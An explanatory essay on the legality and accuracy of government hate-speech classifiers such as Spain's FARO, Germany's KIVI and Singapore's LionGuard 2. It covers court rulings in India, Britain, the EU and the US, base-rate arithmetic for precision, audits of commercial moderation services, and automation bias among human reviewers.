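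Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed on every aspect of the case in January 2024. The government named its fact-check unit on 20 March, and the Supreme Court of India suspended the appointment the next day in *Editors Guild of India Versus Union of India & Ors* (2024). A third Bombay High Court judge, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie in *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024). Six days later, the High Court struck down the amendment in its final judgment, *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024).

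Several of Justice Chandurkar's reasons apply well beyond fact-checking. He found the three words vague because the rules gave no guidance on how to identify such content, which left the decision to the unit's "unguided discretion". "Misleading" troubled him most, since it could mean many things. A good labelling guide would partly answer this objection. The government's lawyer had also promised that the unit would leave satire and political opinion alone, but the judge gave that no weight because one government's assurance does not bind the next. An internal guide that exempts satire has the same weakness if officials can rewrite it at will.

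He also held that the amendment went beyond its parent statute. Parliament had allowed ministers to make rules on blocking procedures and guidelines for platforms, but they had used that power to create new substantive law. The government also had not shown that it had laid the amendment before Parliament, as the statute required. An authority could similarly exceed its statute in a labelling guide, where nobody outside the authority would notice. For example, it could tell staff to label all negative generalisations when the statute prohibits only incitement.

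The result of this test depends on what an authority does with its categories. In Spain, for example, the immigration statute sets up the observatory to study and analyse racism and to propose action. Counting lawful prejudice fits that mandate easily. Asking platforms to remove posts fits a little less easily, although any user may ask too. Penalties based on the count would need a separate statute.

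The judges also disagreed about intent. An older part of the Indian rule covered people who "knowingly and intentionally" spread falsehoods, and Justice Neela Gokhale, who voted to uphold the amendment, thought those words also limited the fact-check unit. But Justice Chandurkar thought a platform would lose its protection for leaving up a post the unit had identified, even if the author believed it. Software that looks only at text can similarly remove the requirement of knowledge and intent, even if no one amends the rule.

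His objection that the government had become the judge in its own cause applies less widely. The unit ruled on claims about the government, but most posts that abuse immigrants are not about the government, so a hate classifier does not usually raise this problem. Britain's disinformation platform could come closer to raising it if its analysts classified criticism of ministers, and so could the part of FARO's wide layer that covers support for particular immigration policies.

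Justice Gokhale's opinion contains the best case for the rule. She held that a court would always make the final decision, and that nobody could presume officials were biased merely because the government had appointed them. She also thought platforms could comply by adding a disclaimer. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) criticises her view that "a fact cannot be fake" as too simple for most online argument, in which people dispute what official figures mean. Her point about courts is stronger, but it depends on platforms being willing to go to court. No platform had challenged the rule, even though platforms stood to lose their legal protection under it.

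The ruling also has a gap. Verfassungsblog's *The Bombay High Court Dismisses the Ministry of Truth* (2024) points out that the government could replace "fake or false or misleading" with grounds on which the Indian constitution already permits limits on speech, such as public order and defamation. The new category would have a basis in the constitution, but officials could still order removals without giving anyone a hearing. In *Shreya Singhal* the Supreme Court had upheld a separate blocking power, section 69A, partly because officials had to find blocking necessary and record their reasons. Copying the constitution's wording into a classifier would not add those safeguards.

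The amendment is void for now, because on 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment (Bawa 2026, *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*). Lawyers again argued over the undefined word "misleading", according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, and the court said it would lay down principles for curbing misinformation. The Supreme Court Observer's case page, *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, last updated on the day of that hearing, lists the dispute as pending. When the challengers asked who decides what is fake, the government replied "when we see it, we know it is fake" (The Wire, *Apex court urges balance, Union govt says no intention to curb comedy*), which would give labellers little guidance.

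### Published law and the Bridges case

The European Convention on Human Rights permits restrictions on speech only if they are "prescribed by law". In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that people must be able to find the law and to foresee, to a reasonable degree, what it means for them. The law must also limit officials' discretion.

In *Silver v United Kingdom* (1983), the European Court of Human Rights considered internal prison rules that were much like a labelling guide. Prison staff had stopped inmates' letters by following orders and instructions, many of them unpublished. The court held that these did not have the force of law, but that they could help to show the restrictions were foreseeable, only to the extent that prisoners knew what was in them. On that reasoning, a ministry that blocks posts cannot rely on a detailed secret guide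 to make up for a vague statute.

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) applied similar principles to software. The police had mounted cameras on vans in Cardiff and compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that this violated his right to private life, which the Convention allows states to limit only "in accordance with the law". The Court of Appeal for England and Wales agreed. Data protection law, a national code on surveillance cameras and the force's own policies governed the system, but they left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. One watchlist category covered people the police wanted intelligence about, which could include almost anyone.

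The court in *Bridges* counted published police policies as part of the legal framework, and clearer policies could have fixed the problem without a new act of Parliament. It also rejected the claim that the use of the cameras had been disproportionate. The ruling is therefore fairly moderate, and more useful to a government that wants to run such a system lawfully than campaigners sometimes suggest.

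The requirement to limit discretion also applies to content classifiers, at least where collecting and analysing posts interferes with private life or where the authority restricts speech, because the Convention uses almost the same test for both rights. OBERAXE's staff add profiles for FARO to follow, and the German authorities use keywords to choose what KIVI examines. These choices resemble the police's decisions about whose face goes on the list and where to park the van. But unlike the passers-by whose faces the police scanned, the people whose posts FARO and KIVI collect chose to make them public, so a court might see a milder interference and accept looser rules.

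The court also held that the police had breached their statutory duty, which applies to all British public authorities, to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes, among other groups. Bridges had not proved that the software worked less well on women or ethnic minorities, but the police had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether it did. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. Having an officer check each match did not satisfy the duty, because the duty concerned what the force had to investigate beforehand, and officers also make mistakes.

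This holding applies directly to classifiers in Britain, because the equality duty covers almost everything a public authority does. A department that bought a hate speech classifier would have to ask whether it flagged, for example, Black British slang or Muslim religious phrases more often than similar speech by others. A supplier's trade secrets would not excuse the department from asking. Courts elsewhere could treat the ruling as persuasive but would not be bound by it, and a claimant there would need a local equality law.

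### Criteria that change as the system learns

The EU's Court of Justice considered automated screening in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive lets police units compare air passengers' booking data against databases and "pre-determined" criteria to find people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Belgian human rights league challenged the national law implementing the directive. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

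It held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. The judges worried that such a system might be so opaque that nobody could explain why it had picked out a particular passenger. That would undermine the human check on each match and could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. The criteria also had to be specific to the threat, non-discriminatory and regularly reviewed.

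The ruling doesn't clearly prohibit a model that engineers train, freeze and test, and that an official approves before use. Such a model applies the same criteria to everyone until somebody replaces it. Some accounts therefore go too far when they treat the ruling as a ban on machine learning. A system that updated itself every night from staff clicks that day would be much harder to defend.

KIVI and FARO both improve with feedback from staff, so it matters who approves the changes. If an employee corrects a label and the software adjusts thousands of internal weights in response, the employee has reviewed that example, but it is debatable whether anyone has reviewed the new criteria. For a filter as quick to retrain as LionGuard 2, properly reviewing each version before approving it takes longer than making it.

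The ban itself applies to content only by analogy, because it rests on one word in a directive about passengers. The reasoning about remedies applies more directly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy whenever a state applies EU law, which can include removing posts under the Digital Services Act. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council had already reached a similar result for public decisions in general, holding that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. That rule would also apply to a decision to take down someone's post.

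### Whether a threshold is a rule

If a labelling guide or threshold legally counts as a rule, an authority may have to publish it and, in some countries, consult the public first. In the United States, federal agencies generally have to propose a binding rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. They can skip these steps for interpretations of existing law and for policy statements that leave officials free to decide otherwise.

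American courts have dealt for decades with disputes over the numbers agencies use to apply general rules. In *Community Nutrition Institute v Young* (1987), the Food and Drug Administration had announced that it might take action against corn with more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison from mould. The agency called the figure guidance, but the federal appeals court in Washington found that the agency treated it as binding and should have consulted the public on it. In *Hoctor v Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required animal enclosures to be structurally sound, and an internal memo instructed inspectors to insist on eight-foot fences around big cats. The appeals court in Chicago refused to enforce the memo's figure against a man with a six-foot fence, because a requirement of eight feet rather than seven could not be derived from the words "structurally sound".

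The government sometimes wins, as it did in *American Mining Congress v Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993). Mines had to report diagnoses of lung disease, and the agency announced which grade of chest X-ray counted as a diagnosis. The court treated this as an interpretation that needed no consultation. An agency defending a classifier would cite that case and argue that its threshold only interprets "hate speech". That would be difficult, because the X-ray grade was a point on an established medical scale, whereas a score of 0.7 means something different in every model. Retraining the same model can also change which posts score above 0.7.

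These decisions would apply directly to an American federal agency, although one that blocked lawful speech would have a much bigger problem with the First Amendment. They also suggest how to think about thresholds elsewhere. If crossing the threshold blocks the post, the threshold works as a rule, whatever the authority calls it. If crossing it sends the post to someone who makes a fresh decision, the threshold is closer to an instruction about where to look, and authorities have always had some freedom over that. But if staff almost always confirm what the software flags, the threshold has become a rule in practice.

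The case for treating the labelling guide as a rule is usually stronger than the case for the threshold, because the guide defines what the authority considers harmful. The UK Supreme Court set out a helpful test in *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), where the Home Office had detained foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. The court held that authorities must publish what people need to know about a policy to make meaningful representations before a decision. A person whose post might be removed needs to know whether the authority counts irony, quotation or calls for deportation as hate. The precise score matters much less to them, unless it decides the case.

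Publication and consultation are separate duties. British law imposes no general duty to consult, though a statute, a promise or an established practice can create one. Spain generally requires public consultation before the government adopts a regulation. That requirement does not generally cover internal instructions to staff, which officials may publish when the effects on people make that advisable. OBERAXE published its method note, which many authorities would not have done, but no general rule required it to consult the public first on what the wide layer should include.

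Publishing the guide could help people evade the classifier. That risk is a good reason to withhold keyword lists and current scores, but a much weaker reason to withhold definitions and worked examples, since a prohibition that works only while people don't know what it covers is hard to call law. Slang also changes within weeks, too fast for an authority to hold a public consultation on each new insult. The authority could still consult when it changes what counts as harm, and let engineers add new insults to categories the public has already had a chance to see.

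## How often the classifier is wrong, and what human review corrects

A government could publish its labelling guide, consult the public on it and still run a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong. The share of flags that are wrong depends on three numbers, and official announcements rarely include all three.

### Precision and the base rate

Two of the numbers are recall and the base rate. The third is the false-positive rate, the share of content outside the category that the classifier flags anyway. Together they determine precision:

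precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a classifier scans one million posts, catches 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 1% of the posts are hateful, it correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 hateful posts and wrongly flags 9,900 of the other 990,000, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. If only 0.1% of the posts are hateful, the same classifier produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls from 48% to 8%.

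Real base rates can be lower still. Facebook estimated in late 2021 that hate speech accounted for about three in every 10,000 content views on its platform. At that rate, the same classifier would be right about 270 times and wrong almost 10,000 times. KIVI and FARO probably avoid a ratio this bad because they search by keyword first, which raises the base rate among the posts they analyse.

An authority can also raise the threshold. The last row of the table shows the result if this cuts recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%.

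| Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Hateful posts missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 300 | 41% |

Compared with the row above, the authority misses 200 more hateful posts but flags almost 9,000 fewer innocent ones, or about 45 fewer for each extra miss. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to flagged posts. If they go to a trained reader, reviewing 45 innocent posts to find one more threat of violence may be justified, but blocking 45 innocent posts to catch one more insult is much harder to defend.

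After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza. According to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the change reduced the risk of missing violent or hateful posts but also caused Meta to remove a great deal of content that broke no rule. In one case, its systems took down footage of a strike during Israeli operations in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both times on a classifier score and without human review. A ministry would also be tempted to lower its thresholds after a terrorist attack, when the public most needs to see the news.

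### The 2018 Home Office figures

The accuracy figures for Britain's terrorism classifier apply only to the version that Faculty built for the 2018 launch, but they are still useful practice in reading such claims. The Home Office announced that the tool could detect 94% of Islamic State propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", and that only 50 of one million randomly selected videos would need additional human review.

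The 94% figure is recall. The 99.995% "accuracy" figure is almost certainly the share of innocent videos that the tool does not flag, because the remaining 0.005% equals fifty in a million. That error rate also matches the team's target of at most five wrong flags per 100,000 innocent videos.

Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are right, which is a nearly useless measure for rare content. If one video in 100,000 were Islamic State propaganda, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, which is higher than the Home Office's figure.

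The tool's false-positive rate of 0.005% is very good, but the announcement gave no base rate, so nobody could calculate the tool's precision from it. If one video in 10,000 on a platform were propaganda, a million videos would produce 94 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the flags would be correct. If it were one in 100,000, there would be roughly nine correct flags and the same 50 wrong ones, so about one flag in six would be correct. A platform could manage either result if it had someone to check the flags.

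The weaker point is the choice of random videos. Most uploads look nothing like Islamic State propaganda, so the tool can easily avoid flagging them. News reports and documentaries that reuse the group's footage are much harder to tell apart from propaganda, but a random million videos contains few of them. The tool could have flagged a large share of those reports without exceeding 50 flags per million. The Home Office disclosed that the model was trained on over 1,000 propaganda videos but did not describe the test set, so a war correspondent could not have worked out how likely the tool was to flag her own uploads.

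### LionGuard 2's benchmarks

Tan and colleagues tested LionGuard 2, its predecessor and six other moderation systems on 17 sets of texts, all at a threshold of 0.5. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as a score out of 100.

On RabakBench, a local-language test set, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 for Singlish, compared with 69.6 for the best commercial rival. LionGuard 2 also did well in Chinese (87.8) and Malay (78.4), although one table in the paper gives these two scores the other way round. In Tamil it scored only 66.6, below Google's filter at 73.4 and slightly below the first LionGuard.

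Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, so this is a real weakness in a government service. Adding training texts that an OpenAI model had translated into Tamil made the results worse. The team suspects the translations lost the toxicity of the originals or got the context wrong.

An F1 score combines wrong flags and missed harmful texts into one number. A score of 88 could mean precision of 80% and recall of 98%, with a fifth of the flags wrong, or the reverse, with a fifth of the harmful texts getting through. So the Tamil result does not show whether Tamil speakers would get more unjustified refusals from a government chatbot or weaker protection from abuse. F1 also changes with the share of harmful texts in the test set, so nobody can convert it into an error rate for the live service.

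One score is a perfect 100, but that test set contains only unsafe prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would also score 100.

Scores for individual harm categories are much lower, between 30 and 70 for all the systems, depending on the category. Software is evidently better at detecting that a text is harmful than at identifying the type of harm.

LionGuard 2 handles sloppy typing well. When the team added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case, LionGuard 2's Singlish score fell by 1.5 points, while that of OpenAI's moderation service fell by almost 12.

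### Errors by group, dialect and politics

Governments can also buy ready-made moderation services, as the German authorities did with Amazon's image recognition. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services for text, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's sister company Jigsaw, which owns Perspective, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The services may have improved since then, but the audit is still one of the most thorough public comparisons.

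On a large set of online comments, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the acceptable ones and missed 8.1% of the hateful ones. Google's missed 1.8% of the hateful comments but flagged 58.4% of the acceptable ones. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% and missed 20.9%. Hartmann and colleagues noticed that the services often ranked texts better than they classified them, which suggests that badly chosen thresholds cause some of the errors.

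Half of the texts in these test sets were hateful, so the results look much better than they would in practice. If 1% of posts were hateful, only about 11% of flags would be correct at Amazon's error rates. That estimate is probably too low for posts in general, because benchmark texts are harder to classify than most posts. It may be more accurate for a system like FARO, whose keyword searches pick out posts about migrants and minorities, which are harder to classify.

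All five services performed poorly on hate speech that avoids slurs. On a partly machine-written test set of such texts, Amazon's service missed 52% and Perspective missed 75%. The services also relied heavily on the names of groups when classifying texts. In one test, Google's service received 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic, and labeled 385 as toxic.

A model could get such results because the texts about some groups happen to be harder to classify, so the team also ran a more controlled test. They changed only the word for a group in a sentence and compared the scores. Most minority terms raised the score, although terms for Latin Americans often lowered it. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, that increase is enough to get a harmless sentence flagged if it would otherwise score 0.3.

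This matters for Spain because a message enters FARO's narrow layer only if it refers directly to people in a listed group. A rule-based system might handle words for these groups better than the commercial models did, since engineers can write exceptions. But this needs testing, and OBERAXE does not appear to have published error rates for any group. In Britain, the equality duty that the court enforced in *Bridges* would require a public body to investigate how the system performs for each group.

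The evidence on dialect is thinner. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts and attributed between 1% and 7% of each service's errors to dialect. Up to 10% involved people reclaiming a slur for their own group, and 6% to 9% were replies arguing against hatred. These figures break down the errors by type but don't measure how much more likely dialect speakers are to be wrongly flagged. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of that, though it is older. It found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets.

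After reading the errors, the two researchers also questioned some of the labels used to score Perspective. They thought that 13% of its supposed false positives were hateful after all, and they were unsure about another 11%. Any published error rate for hate speech therefore depends on whose labels are treated as correct. A ministry that tests a classifier against its own officials' labels is measuring how closely the classifier agrees with those officials.

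Large language models can now do the same job from written instructions, without special training, but they disagree with each other. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes ran more than 1.3 million invented sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, including general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems often classified the same sentence differently, and they differed more over groups defined by class or education than over groups defined by race or sexual orientation. Newer models may well be more accurate, but if two good ones give different answers, a government that picks one supplier over the other is partly deciding what counts as hate.

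Instructions can also shift a model's politics. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Stefano Civelli and colleagues told models to adopt personas with different political views. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the personas differed in how readily they called content harmful, and on political material they tended to defend their own side. This shows that people can steer the models, not that the models lean one way by default. It is still worrying for a state classifier, because an official could tilt it by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions, and the usual accuracy test might not reveal the change.

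### How much people check

Governments usually answer worries about errors by pointing out that a person makes the decision. Human review helps only if the reviewer looks at the flagged item and is willing to disagree with the software.

Spain's Ministry of Inclusion reported in January 2026 that FARO had detected 808,176 messages in 2025, somewhat fewer than the total the government published later. OBERAXE had planned for staff to review a sample of 3,500, or 0.43% of the January figure. Staff had already reported 2,871 items to platforms in 2024, before FARO existed, so human capacity had grown much less than the software's reach.

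But 0.43% isn't a true review rate, because the total includes the wide layer, which isn't sampled. If the narrow layer made up a tenth of all detected messages, staff would review about 4% of it, but the split isn't published, so the real share is unknown.

A random sample of 3,500 would be large enough for OBERAXE to estimate the narrow layer's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, to within about two percentage points. The method note doesn't describe how staff choose the items. Staff already have to decide which items qualify for a report to a platform, so OBERAXE should know how many fail. Publishing that number each month would take almost no extra work and would do more for FARO's credibility than announcing another record removal rate.

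In Germany, staff are supposed to check every KIVI flag, and the workload seems manageable. According to MA HSH's *Bericht 2025*, the authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein checked 3,475 online items from all sources in 2025, which is about 14 per working day.

It is harder to find out how often the checkers agree with KIVI. Eschricht, an AfD member of Berlin's parliament, asked the city's government how many of KIVI's finds staff had judged legally relevant, by year and type of offence (*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Telemedienaufsicht*, 2026). The media authority for Berlin and Brandenburg replied that it keeps no such breakdown. It also keeps no list of the sites or kinds of content that produce the most hits, and none of its employees works only on KIVI.

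Other authorities publish figures that come close to showing how often their classifiers are wrong. In a brochure, Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025), the authority that commissioned KIVI, reports that 50% of suspected cases lead to criminal investigations. That is an impressive result if "suspected cases" means everything the software flags. But if it means cases that staff have already confirmed, the figure reflects how prosecutors respond to cases referred by lawyers and is very little evidence of how accurate the software is.

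The second reading seems more likely. *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter* (Wagner, 2026), another AfD question, cites press reports that KIVI has identified about 130,840 potential violations. Half of those would be about 65,000 investigations, but the brochure counts only about 11,600 violations that staff had checked and reported by July 2024. Dividing 11,600 by 130,840 would not give a confirmation rate, because the two figures are about two years apart and some violations, such as freely accessible pornography, may never go to the police. Wagner, a member of the North Rhine-Westphalian parliament, rightly asked his state government how many suspicions had proved unfounded.

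Bavaria's figures also omit the number of posts flagged. BLM, the state's media authority, sent prosecutors 51 suspected criminal hate posts in 2025 and passed another 60 cases to the federal police. It found most of its criminal cases through monitoring with KIVI. BLM appears to refer cases sparingly, but without the number of flags, nobody can tell how many innocent posts officials read to find them.

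### Automation bias and training on reviewers' decisions

Even a published confirmation rate wouldn't by itself show how accurate the software is. If staff confirmed 95% of flags, the software might be excellent, or staff might be approving whatever it flags.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students missed it more often than students without an aid. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong and their instruments contradicted it.

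People don't always defer more to an algorithm than to a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this on public decisions in the Netherlands. In their first two experiments, participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. But in the second, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. This tendency could make reviewers less likely to correct software that already gives minority terms higher scores.

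KIVI shows staff an item's probable category before they open it, which protects them from shocks but also shapes what they expect to see. An authority could check whether the label sways them by having a second person judge some items without it, or by mixing in posts it already knows to be lawful. If reviewers confirm many of the planted posts as unlawful, the authority has found a problem it could not have seen from the confirmation rate.

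When the base rate is low, reviewers' small lapses add up. Suppose that, in the earlier case of 900 right flags and 9,990 wrong ones, reviewers confirm every right flag and reject 90% of the wrong ones. They would still confirm 999 wrong flags, more than half of all the flags they confirm. At one minute per flag, the work would also take a single reviewer more than four weeks, and nobody stays equally careful for that long. At benefits agencies, software errors have already led to thousands of wrong official decisions.

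If the classifier is then trained on the confirmed posts, those 999 mistakes will tend to raise the scores it gives similar innocent posts. The authority's statistics may even improve, because the classifier and its reviewers will agree more often.

A reviewer at Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of prohibited images, and software that matches copies of those images removed it across the platform. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. Meta's software does not learn from examples, so engineers could correct the mistake by deleting the image from the bank. A state classifier trained on the reviewer's decision would be harder to fix, because engineers would have to find the wrong label and retrain the model.

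To estimate how many harmful posts the classifier missed, staff have to read posts it did not flag, very few of which are harmful. In the same example, a random sample of 3,500 unflagged posts would most likely contain no hateful posts. It is better to sample mainly posts that scored just below the threshold, along with complaints from the public, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

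### How much error EU law tolerates

The EU's Court of Justice considered the accuracy of upload filters in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, large sharing platforms are liable for infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to prevent them, which in practice often requires automatic filtering. Poland asked the court to annul the main filtering obligations, arguing that they would restrict free expression.

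The court upheld them but said that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between unlawful and lawful content, and so could block lawful communications, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that platforms cannot be required to block uploads if they would have to assess the content independently to find it unlawful. Platforms can fairly easily identify copies of a film without such an assessment once the studio has supplied the necessary information, but a post about deporting asylum seekers requires one because its legality depends on context and intent.

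The ruling concerns copyright filters that companies run. Its reasoning should apply at least as strongly when a state acting within the scope of EU law blocks posts itself, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights then binds the state directly. It applies much less clearly to software that only suggests what an official should read.

The judges did not say how many errors are too many. Their adviser, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, had gone further in his July 2021 opinion, arguing that authorities should rule out automatic filters wherever current technology produces a significant rate of false positives. That test does not specify which rate to use. In the example with a base rate of 0.1%, the filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts, but 92% of the posts it flags are innocent. Both figures are correct, so a government could cite the first to defend the filter even if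 a blocked speaker cited the second. If flagged posts are blocked without review, the second figure seems closer to the court's concern because it measures how much of the blocked speech is innocent.

A right to complain afterwards does not make up for a bad filter. The directive requires platforms to provide human review of complaints, but the court treated this as an extra safeguard for lawful posts that platforms block by mistake despite the limits on filtering.

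## When a flag becomes an act of the state

Most flags that result in any action first prompt an official to ask a platform to look at a post. The platform finds that the post breaks its terms of service and removes it. If the speaker complains, officials can answer that the company made the decision, while the company can answer that the speaker agreed to its terms, and perhaps that it acted on a government request. Free speech rights generally bind states rather than companies, and judicial review generally requires an act by a public body, so a speaker who can't attribute the removal to the state may have no public law case.

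Several Indian journalists and creators had posts blocked or removed in July 2026, while police in Delhi were looking for abusive posts about the prime minister. Rout (2026), in *As cops target ‘offensive’ posts, Jantar Mantar reportage and reels are disappearing*, reports that Instagram blocked an interview by the journalist Yaqut Ali within minutes, in India only, citing the Information Technology Act. Jyoti Yadav, another creator, lost three videos and received a notice that named no agency. Instagram removed a video by Raghav Trivedi about an attack on protesters, apparently under its own rule on child abuse. Neither Rout nor the three creators could establish how many of these removals the police had requested.

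### Consequences in order of force

The consequences of a flag differ mainly in what happens to the platform if it does nothing.

| What follows the flag | Example | Who restricts the speech | What a speaker would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | FARO's monthly counts | Nobody | That collecting or labelling the post was itself unlawful |
| Public ranking | HODIO, as planned | Possibly a platform that wants a better score | That the ranking caused this removal |
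| Referral | Links from Britain's disinformation unit | The platform, under its own terms | That the request was coercive or amounted to an official decision |
| Priority referral | OBERAXE's second report of a post | The platform, after giving the request special attention | The same, with the special channel as evidence |
| Notice that threatens liability protection | India's Sahyog portal | The platform, to avoid legal risk | That the notice was unlawful or bypassed required safeguards |
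| Removal order | A removal notice under Australia's Online Safety Act | The platform, because the law compels it | That the order was unlawful |

A ranking puts little pressure on a platform to remove any single post, but it could affect a great many posts at once. A platform that wanted to improve its score could lower its own removal thresholds without any official requesting a particular removal. A speaker whose post was removed would then have almost nothing to attribute to the government.

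Britain offers a fairly pure example of a referral. *Counter-Disinformation Unit* (DCMS, 2023), a privacy notice from the culture department, says the unit may send a platform links to content that might break the platform's rules, and that the platform then decides what to do. The unit moved to the technology department that year.

In the EU, a referral can have more legal effect than its wording suggests. Under the Digital Services Act, a precise and well-founded notice can give a platform knowledge of illegal content, and a platform that knows and does nothing can lose its protection from liability. A referral that alleges a crime therefore puts more pressure on the platform than one that alleges only a breach of its terms. The Act also requires platforms to prioritize notices from approved "trusted flaggers", though not to agree with them.

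A government chatbot that refuses a citizen's question doesn't fit on this scale, because there is no platform between the state and the citizen. If LionGuard 2 blocks the question, the state's own software has blocked it, and nobody can blame a company's terms of service. It is harder to say whether the refusal affected any right.

### Spain's ordinary and priority notifications

OBERAXE's routine provides evidence of how much the sender's identity matters, because its staff use the priority channel only for posts that stay up after an ordinary report. In December 2025, platforms removed 24% of the notified posts after the ordinary report and another 38% after the priority one, according to Spain's Ministry of Inclusion. These add up to the overall removal rate of 62%, so both appear to be shares of all notified posts. If so, platforms left up 76% of the posts after the ordinary report,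 then removed half of those after the priority one.

The gap was wider in May 2026. Digital Watch's *Spain reports higher removal of online hate speech content* (2026) gives 12% for the ordinary route and 53% for the priority route. It describes the 53% as a share of removed content, but the two figures again add up to the overall removal rate of 65%. If both are shares of all reported posts, platforms removed about 60% of the posts they had left up after the first report.

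The posts had not changed in between. Some users probably deleted theirs, and a second report from anyone might prompt another review, but much of the difference probably comes from the sender's status. Platforms may trust OBERAXE, whose staff have checked each item, in which case they would be deferring to an expert rather than giving in to a threat. Even so, the figures make it hard for a government to argue that platforms would have removed the same posts without its involvement.

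The December percentages aren't based on the 28,978 messages that the ministry's summary calls "reported". That word is a mistake, because the same announcement later describes them as messages that the system detected, adds them to the year's total of detected messages, and compares them with the number detected in November.

If staff kept to their plan, they notified platforms of at most about 290 posts in December, and platforms removed about 180. The ministry called the rise in the removal rate, from 51% in November to 62%, a record. With random samples of that size, the true rise could be from about 3 to 19 percentage points. Readers could check this estimate if OBERAXE published the number of posts it notifies platforms of each month.

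### Coercion and persuasion in American law

American courts faced this problem long before social media. *Bantam Books v Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but its letters mentioned its duty to recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer usually visited one distributor soon after each notice to ask what he had done about it, and the distributor stopped selling the books.

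The publishers sued, and the Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional. The distributor had not freely chosen to cooperate, because people do not lightly disregard a public officer's thinly veiled threat of prosecution. The publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to the distributor. They were in much the same position as a speaker whose platform receives a referral.

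Officials may still try to persuade, but they may not coerce. In *National Rifle Association v Vullo* (2024), New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had allegedly offered to go easy on an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. The test is whether the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as threatening adverse government action in order to suppress speech. Relevant factors include the official's wording, their power over the recipient, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned consequences. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was still immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

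*Murthy v Missouri* (2024) is closer to a state classifier. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' contacts with platforms about COVID-19 and elections, which included flagging particular posts. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such posts, and had started before many of the contacts. To obtain an order against future pressure, the plaintiffs had to link the restrictions they had already faced to particular officials and show that the same was likely to happen again, which they had not done.

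In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials not to unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech, but the order gives nobody a right to sue. That October, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and the attorney general said publicly that her department had demanded the removal. When the developer sued in December, he could at least cite an official's own account of the demand, which the *Murthy* plaintiffs mostly lacked.

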